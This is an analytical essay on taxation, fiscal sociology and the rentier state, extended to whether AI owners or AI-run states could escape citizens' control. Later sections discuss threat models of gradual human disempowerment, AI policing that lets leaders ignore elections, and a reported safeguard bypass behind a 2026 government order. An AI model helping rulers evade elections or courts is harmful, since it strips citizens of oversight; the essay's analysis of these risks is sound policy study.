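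Governments are also negotiating a tax convention at the United Nations, where poorer countries have more votes than rich ones. Some want it to require members to renegotiate existing tax treaties, as Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reported. This could raise the caps on withholding taxes, but only in treaties between countries that join, and the United States walked out of the talks in 2025. Higher caps would not help a country whose call centres had closed, because it would have no outgoing AI fees to tax. Such a country would gain only from direct aid or from a formula that divided profits among countries by population as well as sales.

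## How dependence on taxpayers shapes government

A government funded mainly by foreign aid, or by a share of foreign companies' profits allocated by formula, would need little money from its own people. Fiscal sociologists have disagreed for more than a century about whether that would make it serve those people better or worse.

### Goldscheid and Schumpeter

The Viennese sociologist Rudolf Goldscheid, who founded fiscal sociology, thought that dependence on taxes made the state a servant of the rich. In *Staatssozialismus oder Staatskapitalismus* (1917), he argued that a state with no property of its own has to borrow from the owners of capital and then tax everyone else to pay them interest. He later wrote that the rising middle classes had wanted a poor state because they could control what it did by controlling its money. He proposed a large levy on private wealth, which the state would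 keep and use to support itself, much as Senator Sanders's fund would hold AI shares. His influence did not last, although his 1917 book sold out immediately and by April 1919 he had a reputation as the world's leading expert on fiscal sociology (Wasserman 2023, *Eccentric Circles*).

*The Crisis of the Tax State* (1918), by the economist Joseph Schumpeter, traces the modern state to a shortage of money. In the late Middle Ages, princes in Germany and Austria paid for their courts and wars out of their own lands, tolls and feudal dues. When mercenary armies became too expensive for them, they asked for money from the estates, the assemblies of nobles, clergy and towns, arguing that a Turkish invasion was a "common exigency" and not a prince's personal quarrel. By agreeing to pay, the estates accepted that some matters were public. They often insisted on collecting and spending the money themselves,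 so taxes created offices and institutions that outlived the wars.

Schumpeter also explained how a tax state could fail. It depends on an economy it does not run, where people work and invest for their own benefit, so it can take only so much before the economy shrinks. He thought it could tax monopoly profits and land rents far more heavily than the profits of entrepreneurs. If the public kept demanding more spending and had the power to get it, the state would eventually reach its limit and collapse. He also foresaw a gentler end, in which economic development gradually made private enterprise, and therefore the tax state, unnecessary.

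Schumpeter did not think the war had brought Austria to either point. Wagner (2011) explains in *Perpetual Crisis in the Tax State* that Schumpeter wanted a one-time levy on wealth to reduce the war debt before returning to ordinary taxation, whereas Goldscheid wanted the state to operate permanently with its own capital. Schumpeter became finance minister in 1919 but left within months, before Austria adopted a levy, and inflation then wiped out most of the debt.

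*The Tax State as Source of Perpetual Crisis* (2015) supports Goldscheid against Schumpeter, arguing that any mixture of private and collective property will produce repeated crises. But tax states have proved more durable than either man expected, and rich countries now collect a far larger share of GDP than they did before the First World War.

### War and consent

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly gave a harsher account of the same history. European rulers needed money and soldiers to fight their rivals, and had to take them from people who resisted. Tilly compared these rulers to racketeers who charge for protection against dangers they partly create. Force was expensive, so rulers also granted courts, assemblies and legal rights in return for cooperation. In a later book, he added that the outcome depended on what there was to tax.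 Dutch rulers had to bargain with rich merchants, while Russian rulers relied on landlords who could coerce peasants.

The political scientist Margaret Levi explained in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) why concessions could leave a ruler richer. Levi assumes that rulers take as much as they can, given their bargaining power, the cost of collecting taxes and how much they care about the future. Collecting taxes costs less when compliance is "quasi-voluntary", meaning that people choose to pay because they expect the ruler to keep promises and others to pay too, although the state will punish them if they refuse. Medieval English kings had less bargaining power than French ones and conceded more to Parliament. But Parliament gave taxpayers a place to agree on a tax and hold one another to it, which eventually made England easier to tax.

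### The bargaining model

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, used economics to work out who gains from such bargains. In their account, owners can keep some of their wealth from a ruler by hiding it, moving it or producing less, and they do more of this when they dislike the ruler's policies. A ruler who cares only about revenue will therefore let owners influence policy, and Bates and Lien conclude that owners may get a better bargain the more mobile their assets are.

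A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a kingdom can choose any policy p between 0, which landowners want, and 1, which merchants want. The policy might be how much to spend on protecting trade at sea. Group i has wealth b_i and prefers policy p_i, and m_i measures how easily it can withhold its wealth. The wealth it leaves within the ruler's reach is:

b_i × [1 − m_i(p − p_i)²]

If both groups pay the same fixed tax rate, revenue is highest when their combined taxable wealth is highest. Setting the derivative to zero gives the policy that raises the most:

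p* = (b₁m₁p₁ + b₂m₂p₂)/(b₁m₁ + b₂m₂)

Each group's influence is its wealth multiplied by its mobility. In the table, landowners have wealth of 80 that they can hardly hide (m = 0.1), while merchants have wealth of 20 that they can easily move (m = 0.8).

| Policy | Landowners' taxable wealth | Merchants' taxable wealth | Revenue at a 10% tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (what landowners want) | 80.0 | 4.0 | 8.4 |
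| 0.2 (in proportion to wealth) | 79.7 | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| 0.67 (what raises most) | 76.4 | 18.2 | 9.5 |
| 1 (what merchants want) | 72.0 | 20.0 | 9.2 |

The merchants own a fifth of the wealth, but the policy ends up two thirds of the way to what they want. If both groups were equally mobile, it would end up only a fifth of the way. The ruler could also keep the merchants by taxing them at a lower rate, which would give them money instead of influence.

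Kuwait had a bargain of this kind before it had oil. Around 1910 its ruler raised taxes on the pearl trade, and several leading merchants moved to Bahrain. He had to back down to get them to return.

Bates and Lien used standard economics to explore a theme from Marxist writing, that particular parts of the private sector can gain control over public policy. Their model is therefore only partly an explanation of democracy. In the model, a peasant who cannot hide a field has little influence over policy, even if the tax is heavy.

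People often confuse the bargaining argument with the claim that paying tax makes citizens demand a say in government. That claim is about motivation, so it could be true even of people who cannot avoid paying, such as employees whose tax comes out of their wages. The bargaining argument is about leverage, which taxpayers could have even if nobody felt strongly about taxes. Both imply that a government with oil money will be less accountable, so comparing oil states with other countries cannot show which is right.

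### Taxation and democracy across countries

The political scientist Michael Ross tested whether taxation leads to democracy in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to government spending, meaning that people paid more for the services they received. He found no such pattern when taxes rose relative to income. This suggests that people object to getting poor value from the government rather than to paying taxes. But the result is a correlation, and taxes may not have caused the change. For example, an economic crisis could force a government to cut services and also bring down its leaders.

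Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied on oil exports were less democratic. This fitted an older theory about the rentier state, which gets most of its money from a resource rather than from taxing its population. The economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran this way in 1970. An oil industry needs few workers, and foreign customers pay for its output, so a government can collect the income without much help from its citizens. It can then spend the money on public jobs and subsidies to keep people content, and on police to control unrest.

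Haber and Menaldo challenged the evidence for this "resource curse" in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries differ in many lasting ways that researchers cannot measure. A country with weak courts, for example, may fail to develop other industries and so depend on oil, and may also be more prone to dictatorship. Comparing it with Denmark would make oil look harmful even if oil had no effect. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, with some data going back to 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as it came to rely on resources. They found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy or made transitions to it less complete.

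In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) re-examined Haber and Menaldo's analysis and accepted that it might be correct for the period before the 1970s, when foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments captured that profit in the 1970s, and from about 1980 Andersen and Ross found a pronounced resource curse, with oil making transitions to democracy less likely. They argued that Haber and Menaldo missed this effect partly by assuming that the relationship between oil and democracy had stayed the same for 200 years.

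The reply is persuasive about the mechanism, because oil cannot free a government from depending on taxpayers if a foreign company keeps the money. The statistical evidence is weaker, since it covers only a few decades and a limited number of oil states, many of them neighbours with similar histories. It also concerns whether autocracies become democratic, so it does not show that oil money turns established democracies into autocracies.

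### Norway and the Gulf

van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, a survey of research on the economics of resource wealth, asks why countries such as Norway and Botswana have done well while others with immense resources have done badly. In Norway's case, the order of events offers a likely answer. Parliament won control over the government in 1884, and all adults could vote by 1913. Norway found its first large oil field in 1969. By then its politicians answered to voters, courts and newspapers, and its tax offices already reached most of the population. Norway kept its taxes on wages and spending, so most adults still had a direct interest in what the government did with public money.

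In the Gulf, oil income arrived while rulers were still building their states. According to Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990), the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar had depended on merchants for revenue, and Kuwait's merchants had led a movement for an elected council in 1938. Oil money removed the ruling families' financial reason to consult the merchants, who largely withdrew from politics in return for a protected share of the new business.

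Masi et al. (2024) also find, using data on government revenue, that income from concentrated resources such as oil fields and mines reduces a state's capacity to raise other taxes, but not in countries whose institutions constrain the executive. This does not prove that strong institutions prevent the damage, because something else could both produce strong institutions and protect the tax system.

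The Gulf states do not perfectly fit the theory that rulers grant representation in exchange for taxes. Kuwaitis paid almost no tax, yet they had an elected parliament for most of the period from 1963 until the emir suspended it in 2024, and it often confronted ministers. Saudi Arabia introduced VAT in 2018 and tripled the rate to 15% in 2020 without giving its people an elected legislature.

### An experiment in Indonesia

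Experiments can separate the effect of taxation from other differences between countries. *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler, 2012) reports one with 1,863 randomly chosen adults in 93 villages in Blora, an Indonesian district. The district gets most of its money from central government transfers and expects income from oil and gas.

Canvassers visited people at home and paid them for their time. Members of the "windfall" group received 10,000 rupiah, about a dollar. The canvasser used a separate 10,000 rupiah to represent the district's income per person, and showed that 8,000 came from transfers, resources and other windfalls. Members of the "tax" group received 14,000 rupiah but had to hand over 4,000 as a simulated tax, so both groups kept the same amount. This tax made up 40% of the district income shown to them. Half of each group also learned that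 only about 30% of the district's budget was spent on services for citizens. Most people had guessed about 55%.

In the tax group, 81% wanted to learn more about how the district spent its money, compared with 76% in the windfall group. But the tax group was no more willing to contact officials or join a demonstration. Paler also gave everyone a postcard for asking the government to do better or saying they were satisfied. About 78% in both groups returned it, which meant walking to a mailbox, typically about ten minutes away. The tax group was somewhat more critical, but only among people who had not seen the spending figures.

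These effects seem to have come from the belief that the government was spending taxpayers' money, rather than from the loss of the 4,000 rupiah. Paler found no sign that the tax made people angrier with the government or more confident of their power over it. But the tax group believed that taxes supplied 38% of the district's revenue, compared with 10% in the windfall group, and its members were slightly more likely to think that the money belonged to citizens.

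Paler published the experiment in 2013 as *Keeping the Public Purse*. FORRT, which tracks attempts to repeat published research, records that other researchers reanalyzed the original data and reproduced seven of eight claims, four only approximately. The experiment is good evidence that taxation can change attitudes, but the changes were small, and Paler measured most of them minutes after a simulated payment. The spending figures affected people at least as much as the tax did, raising interest in the budget by seven or eight percentage points in both groups. A government funded by windfalls could therefore still face more scrutiny if people knew how it spent the money.

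### A real tax in Congo

Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), studied a property tax in Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government had lost a diamond-rich territory when Congo redrew its provinces in 2015, and its revenue fell by 40%. It turned to the property tax, which hardly anyone had ever paid. Most owners owed about $2 a year, roughly a day's income for a typical household.

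The government sent collectors door to door in a random selection of neighbourhoods. They registered each owner, wrote a taxpayer number on the house and asked for the tax. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves. The study compares 356 neighbourhoods, leaving out one part of the city that could not be surveyed because of violence. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%, and the property tax came to supply nearly 5% of the province's revenue.

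Congo had cancelled its elections, so Weigel measured participation by whether people attended the government's town hall meetings or left anonymous evaluations of its work in a locked box in the city centre. In neighbourhoods without collectors, 16% of the people Weigel's team invited did one or both. The campaign raised this by 5 percentage points, or 31%. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in fares and lost time. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visit, and the effect was no weaker where the gap was longer.

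People who paid the tax were no more likely to take part than those who didn't, but people the collectors had registered were more likely to, whether or not they paid. Weigel thinks bargaining explains this best, because most comments at the meetings asked for public services or a more inclusive government in exchange for future taxes. One person complained that erosion threatened the neighbourhood and the government did nothing, "so why should we pay?" But some who took part had already paid and had nothing left to withhold that year. Residents also came to think that the government had more revenue and wasted less of it, which may have made speaking up seem more worthwhile.

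This is the strongest evidence that a government's attempt to tax people leads them to make demands, but it doesn't show that the government met any of those demands. The effect may also be weaker for other taxes and other people. ICTD, a research centre that studies taxation in developing countries, points out that people notice a collector at the door more than a tax hidden in the price of goods, and that 75% of those at the meetings were men.

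In *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?* (2017), the economist Lucie Gadenne found that Brazilian municipalities used extra local tax revenue to provide more and better school facilities, while extra grants from the central government brought no such improvement. Brazilian mayors have to win elections, so the finding may not apply to rulers who don't.

### Whether the European pattern travels

Weigel does not claim that a tax campaign in Kananga can explain the history of European parliaments, and drawing conclusions about other countries from European history requires just as much care. Moore, a political economist who compares the politics of taxation in rich and poor countries, thinks taxation probably improves governance on balance, but that this depends on many factors nobody yet understands.

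Tilly doubted that newer states would repeat the European experience. Many of them received weapons, training and money from foreign powers, so their rulers could build strong armies without striking bargains at home. Aid and oil income can also reduce rulers' need to bargain. Rulers can also collect taxes by force instead of bargaining, as colonial governments did with hut taxes. Weigel notes that Deborah Boucoyannis has challenged the bargaining account even for Europe, arguing that such accounts understate how much coercion taxation involves.

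### Which links are causal

The table separates the claims by the quality of the evidence for them.

| Claim | Best evidence | Causal or correlation | Where it is known to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking people for tax leads them to make demands | Random assignment in Congo | Causal | A new, visible tax in a poor autocracy |
| Believing that taxes fund the government increases scrutiny | Random assignment in Indonesia | Causal, but small | Attitudes, with little effect on action |
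| Governments spend local taxes better than grants | Comparison of Brazilian municipalities | Probably causal | Elected local governments |
| Oil income keeps autocrats in power | Comparison of countries over time | Disputed correlation | Since about 1980 |
| Resource income weakens other taxes | Comparison of countries over time | Correlation | Where little constrains the executive |
| Owners of mobile wealth gain influence over policy | Theory and historical cases | Plausible, but untested by experiment | Where rulers lack other revenue |

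The bargaining argument holds only if the government needs tax revenue and cannot easily replace it, and if taxpayers can withhold some of it. The experiments did not vary either condition. Employees in rich countries only partly meet the second, because their employers deduct the tax before paying them. Employees can strike, work less or emigrate, but most of their influence over the government probably comes from their votes.

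Nearly all of this research also concerns governments that were starting to tax people or had never needed to, so it offers little guidance on what happens when a democracy stops taxing people who already have the vote. The closest case is Alaska, which abolished its personal income tax in 1980 once it had oil money. Alaskans still elect their governments, although politicians later cut the yearly dividend that voters had defended in 1999. But the United States still taxes Alaskans' wages, and its constitution protects their right to vote.

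## Whether AI owners gain power over the state

Alaskans kept their votes after they stopped paying state income tax, but Alaska still needed people to drill for oil, police its towns and run its offices. Mass automation would remove the need for those workers too. Some writers expect AI owners (the people and companies that own frontier models, the computers they run on, or shares in both) to dominate the state as a result, while others expect the state to ignore everyone, including AI owners.

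### Three outcomes

The literature on AI and political power often merges three outcomes that require very different conditions.

| Outcome | Revenue | Coercion | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poor state that must bargain with AI owners | Owners can withhold most of it, and the state has no substitute | The state cannot seize the owners' assets, or needs their AI to run its police and army | They continue, but winners can afford only what owners agree to |
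| A rich state that no longer needs its citizens | Secure income from taxing or owning AI | Machines do most of the policing and fighting | Absent, rigged or easy to ignore |
| A state that taxes AI owners and answers to voters | Secure income from AI owners | Strong enough to make owners pay, but courts and officials can block illegal orders | Competitive, and governments that lose leave office |

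A state that has to plead with AI owners for money cannot ignore them. A tax that the owners cannot escape would prevent this dependence, but it could also make the state rich enough to ignore its citizens. Whether a rich state serves its citizens or ignores them depends on whether its rulers have to respect elections.

Owners and officials could also become largely the same people. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a scenario in which governments absorb the largest AI companies into the security state as public-private partnerships. Carvalho presents this as unlikely but catastrophic.

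### Gradual Disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any person or AI system seizing power. Their argument about the state has roughly five steps:

1. States serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, officials and workers.
2. AI will replace people in all these roles.
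3. A state that doesn't rely on taxing its citizens' labour will have little incentive to represent them.
4. AI will also give states more influence over what people think and do, which will make it harder for them to resist.
5. Competition will punish states and companies that keep people in charge, so in the end even rulers and owners will lose control.

The history of taxation gives some support to the first step, and the second step is the assumption of mass automation. The third step is less certain. Retired people do little paid work and cannot serve as soldiers, yet governments in rich countries spend more and more on them, largely because they vote. This is only a partial test, though, since retired people live in states that still need workers, and those workers support pensions because they expect to retire too.

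*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, disputes the last step of the argument. If people no longer earn wages, income will go to the owners of capital, who will still be human. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. A few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders could agree to avoid a race that would leave them all without power. If AI systems do what people want, the likely result, according to the notes, is that power concentrates among owners, executives and officials. By the notes' estimate, the loss of control by all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want.

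This is a good defense of the owners, but it concedes the argument about everyone else. The notes also suggest waiting, since a gradual problem will be easier to understand and fix once it appears. That advice is risky if the problem is that people gradually lose their ability to make the government fix things.

### The Intelligence Curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI to oil. It assumes that powerful people and organisations care about everyone else for two reasons: ordinary people produce taxes and profits, and they can threaten the powerful by voting or revolting. Drago and Laine argue that AI will remove the first reason, because machines will produce the taxes and profits. They expect states to live on taxes from AI companies and gain nothing by educating their people. They also argue that a state that taxed those companies heavily to pay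 for a basic income would fall behind its rivals.

The premise about schools is right as far as revenue goes, but parents also vote for schools. Drago and Laine accept that voting can be enough, citing Norway, and call democracy a likely precondition for escaping the curse. So for an existing democracy, the danger they describe depends on what happens to elections.

Their claims about revenue conflict. If competition keeps taxes on AI too low to fund a basic income, the state may be poor, but if those taxes easily cover the state's own costs, it may be able to afford one. Both claims could hold if machines made government very cheap, because the state could then pay for itself and its army from low taxes and have little left for anyone else.

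The premise about competition depends on whether owners can move their capital abroad. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that they would have an incentive to do so if countries did not coordinate the taxes that paid for a basic income, though this is true of only some AI assets.

Oil states vary widely in how well they provide for their people. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per head. Between the early 1970s and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Irwin and colleagues overlook this variation when they use the rentier-state comparison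 to argue for a token tax. They write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman.

### Which AI assets can move

In the bargaining model from the previous section, owners gain influence when they can keep their wealth out of a ruler's reach. Some of an AI company's assets are much easier to move than others. A model is a file, so a company could copy it to another country within hours. The company can also transfer intellectual property on paper and move its headquarters, but it cannot move a finished data centre, the power supply or its customers.

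The same equation shows how much this matters. Suppose AI owners have 80% of the country's wealth and other citizens have 20%. The other citizens want policy 0, and the owners want policy 1. The other citizens' mobility is 0.1. The owners' mobility is 0.8 if the state taxes profits from models and intellectual property, and 0.1 if it taxes data centres and land.

| What the state taxes | Policy that raises most | Taxable wealth under that policy | Taxable wealth if the other citizens get their way |
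|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile assets | 0.97 | 98 | 36 |
| Immobile assets | 0.80 | 98 | 92 |

A ruler who cares only about revenue will side with the owners in both cases, because they have most of the wealth. But an elected government also cares about votes. Siding with voters costs it almost two thirds of its revenue if it taxes mobile assets, compared with about 6%, which it could easily afford, if it taxes immobile assets.

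The state's advantage fades as companies replace their chips, because they can install the new ones elsewhere. But a company that moves its model abroad still needs data centres there and permission to sell to customers at home.

Owners of AI also have a source of power over the state that pearl merchants lacked. Carvalho suggests that AI companies could launch the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country access to critical applications. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. If governments relied on those models for tax collection and policing, they could not easily punish the companies. Good open-weight models would weaken the threat, since a government could run them on its own chips. Carvalho regards competition policy as a critical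 tool for similar reasons.

### Investment strikes

Owners can also pressure a government without moving anything, by investing less. Many political theorists have argued that this forces every government in a capitalist economy to protect profits, because voters suffer when investment falls. Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested the logic of this argument in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988).

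They found that it depends on the tax. Suppose a company earns profit P and invests I of it. Under an ordinary profit tax at rate t, its owners have this much to spend:

(1 − t)P − I

A dollar of investment costs the owners a full dollar, but they keep only 1 − t of what it earns, so they invest less. If the state taxes only profit that the company does not reinvest, they have:

(1 − t)(P − I)

As with the cash-flow tax, the state now shares the cost of investment as well as the return, so owners have no reason to invest less. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that a government with the right taxes could redistribute almost any amount from owners to workers without reducing investment.

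The theory of structural dependence is more accurate when a tax is expected but not yet in force. Suppose owners expect a 50% tax on uninvested profit to start next year. A data centre that costs $1,000 million now and brings in $1,080 million next year would leave them with only $540 million, because they would pay tax on the full $1,080 million without deducting the cost. They would cancel the project, and the economy might slow before the government had passed anything. The government could promise to let them deduct the earlier cost with interest, but the promise would only work if they believed it.

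A tax on uninvested profit raises nothing from owners who reinvest everything, as they might in the AGI-centred stage. The state would then have to tax their capital, and they could again respond by investing less. The state's remaining option would be to build its own data centres, which would be easier if machines did the work.

### What states still control

A data centre needs land, an electricity connection, legal title and protection from theft, and the state controls or regulates all of these. An AI company is also easier to coerce than millions of households, because officials know where it is. But the state may depend heavily on each company. If three companies each paid a fifth of a state's revenue, the government would be reluctant to close one of them.

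According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government used its power over a leading AI company on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. The company said this method had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

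The US government ordered Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the models had been on sale for three days (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic called the order disproportionate but obeyed it. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security problems, report malicious use to officials, and contribute to standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

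This is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies are already beyond a powerful government's control, though few other governments could have given such an order. The order is weaker evidence that a government could tax AI companies heavily, since stopping a sale is easier than making a company pay tax year after year. It also does not show that voters were in control, because the executive acted without a public explanation and a state that ignored its citizens could have done the same.

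In a harsher example, Russian police in 2003 arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, who had funded opposition parties. The government then broke up his oil company, Yukos, over unpaid taxes, and a state-owned company acquired its main oilfields. The government showed that it could defeat one of its largest taxpayers, and it became less accountable in the process.

The best reason to expect accountability to survive is that votes do not depend on paying tax. Many countries once limited the vote to people who owned property or paid certain taxes, but democracies have abandoned those rules. Since 1964 the US Constitution has barred governments from denying citizens a vote in federal elections for not paying a tax. Citizens without wages, who would probably be a large majority, could therefore elect a government that taxed AI owners.

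### Whether AI policing makes votes easier to ignore

A vote has force only if a government that loses an election leaves office. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that dictators have needed supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings. AI that carried out a dictator's commands could replace those supporters. It could do the same for an elected leader who refuses to leave. Today such a leader needs soldiers, judges and tax officials to cooperate, and some may refuse.

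*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI also reduces the cost and labour of ordinary surveillance, and how predictive policing can help a regime act against opponents before they organise. Democracies as well as autocracies buy these surveillance and policing systems.

A simple calculation shows why that could affect what people receive. Suppose a revolt succeeds with probability p and gives people a share v of national output, while a failed revolt gives them nothing. Either way, it costs them c. An elite that wants to avoid a revolt must give them at least:

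θ = pv − c

Suppose a revolt has a 40% chance of success, would give people 75% of output if it succeeded, and would lose them 10% of output either way. People must then get at least 20% of output without revolting for revolt not to be worthwhile. If AI policing halves the chance of success, 5% is enough. If it reduces the chance to 10%, revolt is not worthwhile even if they get nothing.

*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) uses a more detailed version of this model, based on work by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the threat of revolt is temporary, so people don't trust promises that elites make under pressure. Giving people the vote makes those promises last after the threat has passed. The paper cites research showing that European countries between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when the threat of revolution grew. In the 1880s, German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced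 social insurance while banning the socialist party he was competing with.

The European evidence is about how people gained the vote, so it cannot show whether they would lose it if revolt became impossible. The vote has survived many long periods when nobody was close to revolting, but the state still needed people then, and any ruler who abolished elections would have risked strikes and mutinies.

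Economic research also suggests that AI companies' technology could help governments control people. *Economic Origins of Digital Dictatorship and Democracy* (Lane and Li) presents a model in which tools that monopolies use to extract more money from customers spread to the state and make repression cheaper. The model suggests that cheaper repression can make autocracy more acceptable to elites and even to citizens. Detailed records of payments and AI use, which would help a state replace employers' tax reports, could also be used for repression.

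*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* describes civil society, the rule of law and established political parties as a "protective belt" around democracy, but notes that they depend on how power is distributed. Courts could prohibit political surveillance, for example, but someone has to enforce their rulings. AI policing therefore weakens the argument from votes a great deal if the machines obey whoever holds office, but much less if they obey the law and refuse illegal orders.

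### How much influence AI companies have now

AI companies and their investors have tried to influence elections mainly through super PACs, American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI-backed super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

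The largest contest between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent had called her "Data Center Darline", lost despite $4.8 million from groups linked to Leading the Future.

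Sledge (2026) calculated from official records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that, by late October, the groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

These results show that AI companies cannot easily buy elections while voters are paying attention. But the companies have spent only a small part of what they could. A 3% levy on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue alone would have cost about $510 million, more than six times what all the AI super PACs spent. Election results are also weak evidence about lobbying on the details of a tax bill, which few voters follow.

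Some leaders of AI companies have proposed taxes on companies like their own. In a 2021 essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Altman recommended "taxing capital rather than labor". He proposed taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. After ten years, the public would own about 22% of each company, much more than under the single 5% contribution he proposed in 2026. Amodei's suggested levy of 3% of revenue is also modest. Owners may propose small taxes out of generosity, or to head off demands for larger ones.

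In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz call the voluntary plan for public shares a form of corruption, in which AI companies would give shares to Trump in return for weaker regulation. They expect the shares to carry no voting rights, and warn that a later administration could cancel a private agreement. There is no public evidence of such a trade, but their argument that a written law would be safer for both sides is convincing, because the June order showed AI companies how exposed they are to decisions that officials need not explain.

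American states have given up billions of dollars in tax revenue to attract data centres, which is the clearest sign of AI owners' influence. But voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Ramzanali also cites a survey for an advocacy group in which 64% of voters in closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. Congress has not passed such a tax despite this support.

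### Whom each tax makes the state depend on

Ramzanali points out that governments have long used taxes to limit concentrations of power as well as to raise money. But a tax can give power to those who pay it. Of his 34 options, 25 fall mainly on data centres, chip traders, data companies, or AI companies and their business customers. The table compares the main sources of revenue under mass automation.

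| Source of revenue | Whom the state depends on | What they can withhold | Main political danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Everyone who buys, but chiefly AI owners if they have most of the income | Spending | Owners who spend little contribute little |
| Levy on tokens or AI revenue | A few AI companies | Services | Bargaining on the companies' terms |
| Tax on company profits | Companies with mobile profits | Reported profit and new investment | Bargaining on the companies' terms |
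| Tax on data centres' land and power | Data-centre operators | The next data centre | Competition between places |
| Tax on wealth and unrealised gains | Rich residents | Their residence | Special treatment for the richest |
| Voting shares in a public fund | Managers of profitable AI companies | Cooperation and information | A state that no longer needs its citizens |
| Voluntary gifts of shares | The donors | Future gifts | Favours in return |
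| Tax on income from shares that citizens own | Most of the population | Very little individually | Citizens sell their shares to the rich |

Taxes on land and electricity give AI owners the least leverage over a state once the owners have built there. But a government could collect these taxes without its citizens' cooperation, as it can with oil revenue. Public ownership has the same weakness. A public fund protects voters only if they control it, so rules limiting what politicians can do with the fund matter as much as its size.

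Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after their people. Acting early makes sense while voters still have economic leverage, but a token tax would make the state depend on AI companies however early it began. Giving citizens shares during the same years would do more to keep the population financially important. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* cites one such proposal, Julian Le Grand's universal basic capital.

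Owning shares would not give people the power workers have when they strike, because a small shareholder cannot withhold anything the company needs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses giving people leverage comparable to workers' power to withhold labour. A right to withdraw part of a country's computing power might provide that leverage if many people could use it together. But the right would depend on law and on the design of the machines, so a government that could ignore elections might also be able to cancel it.
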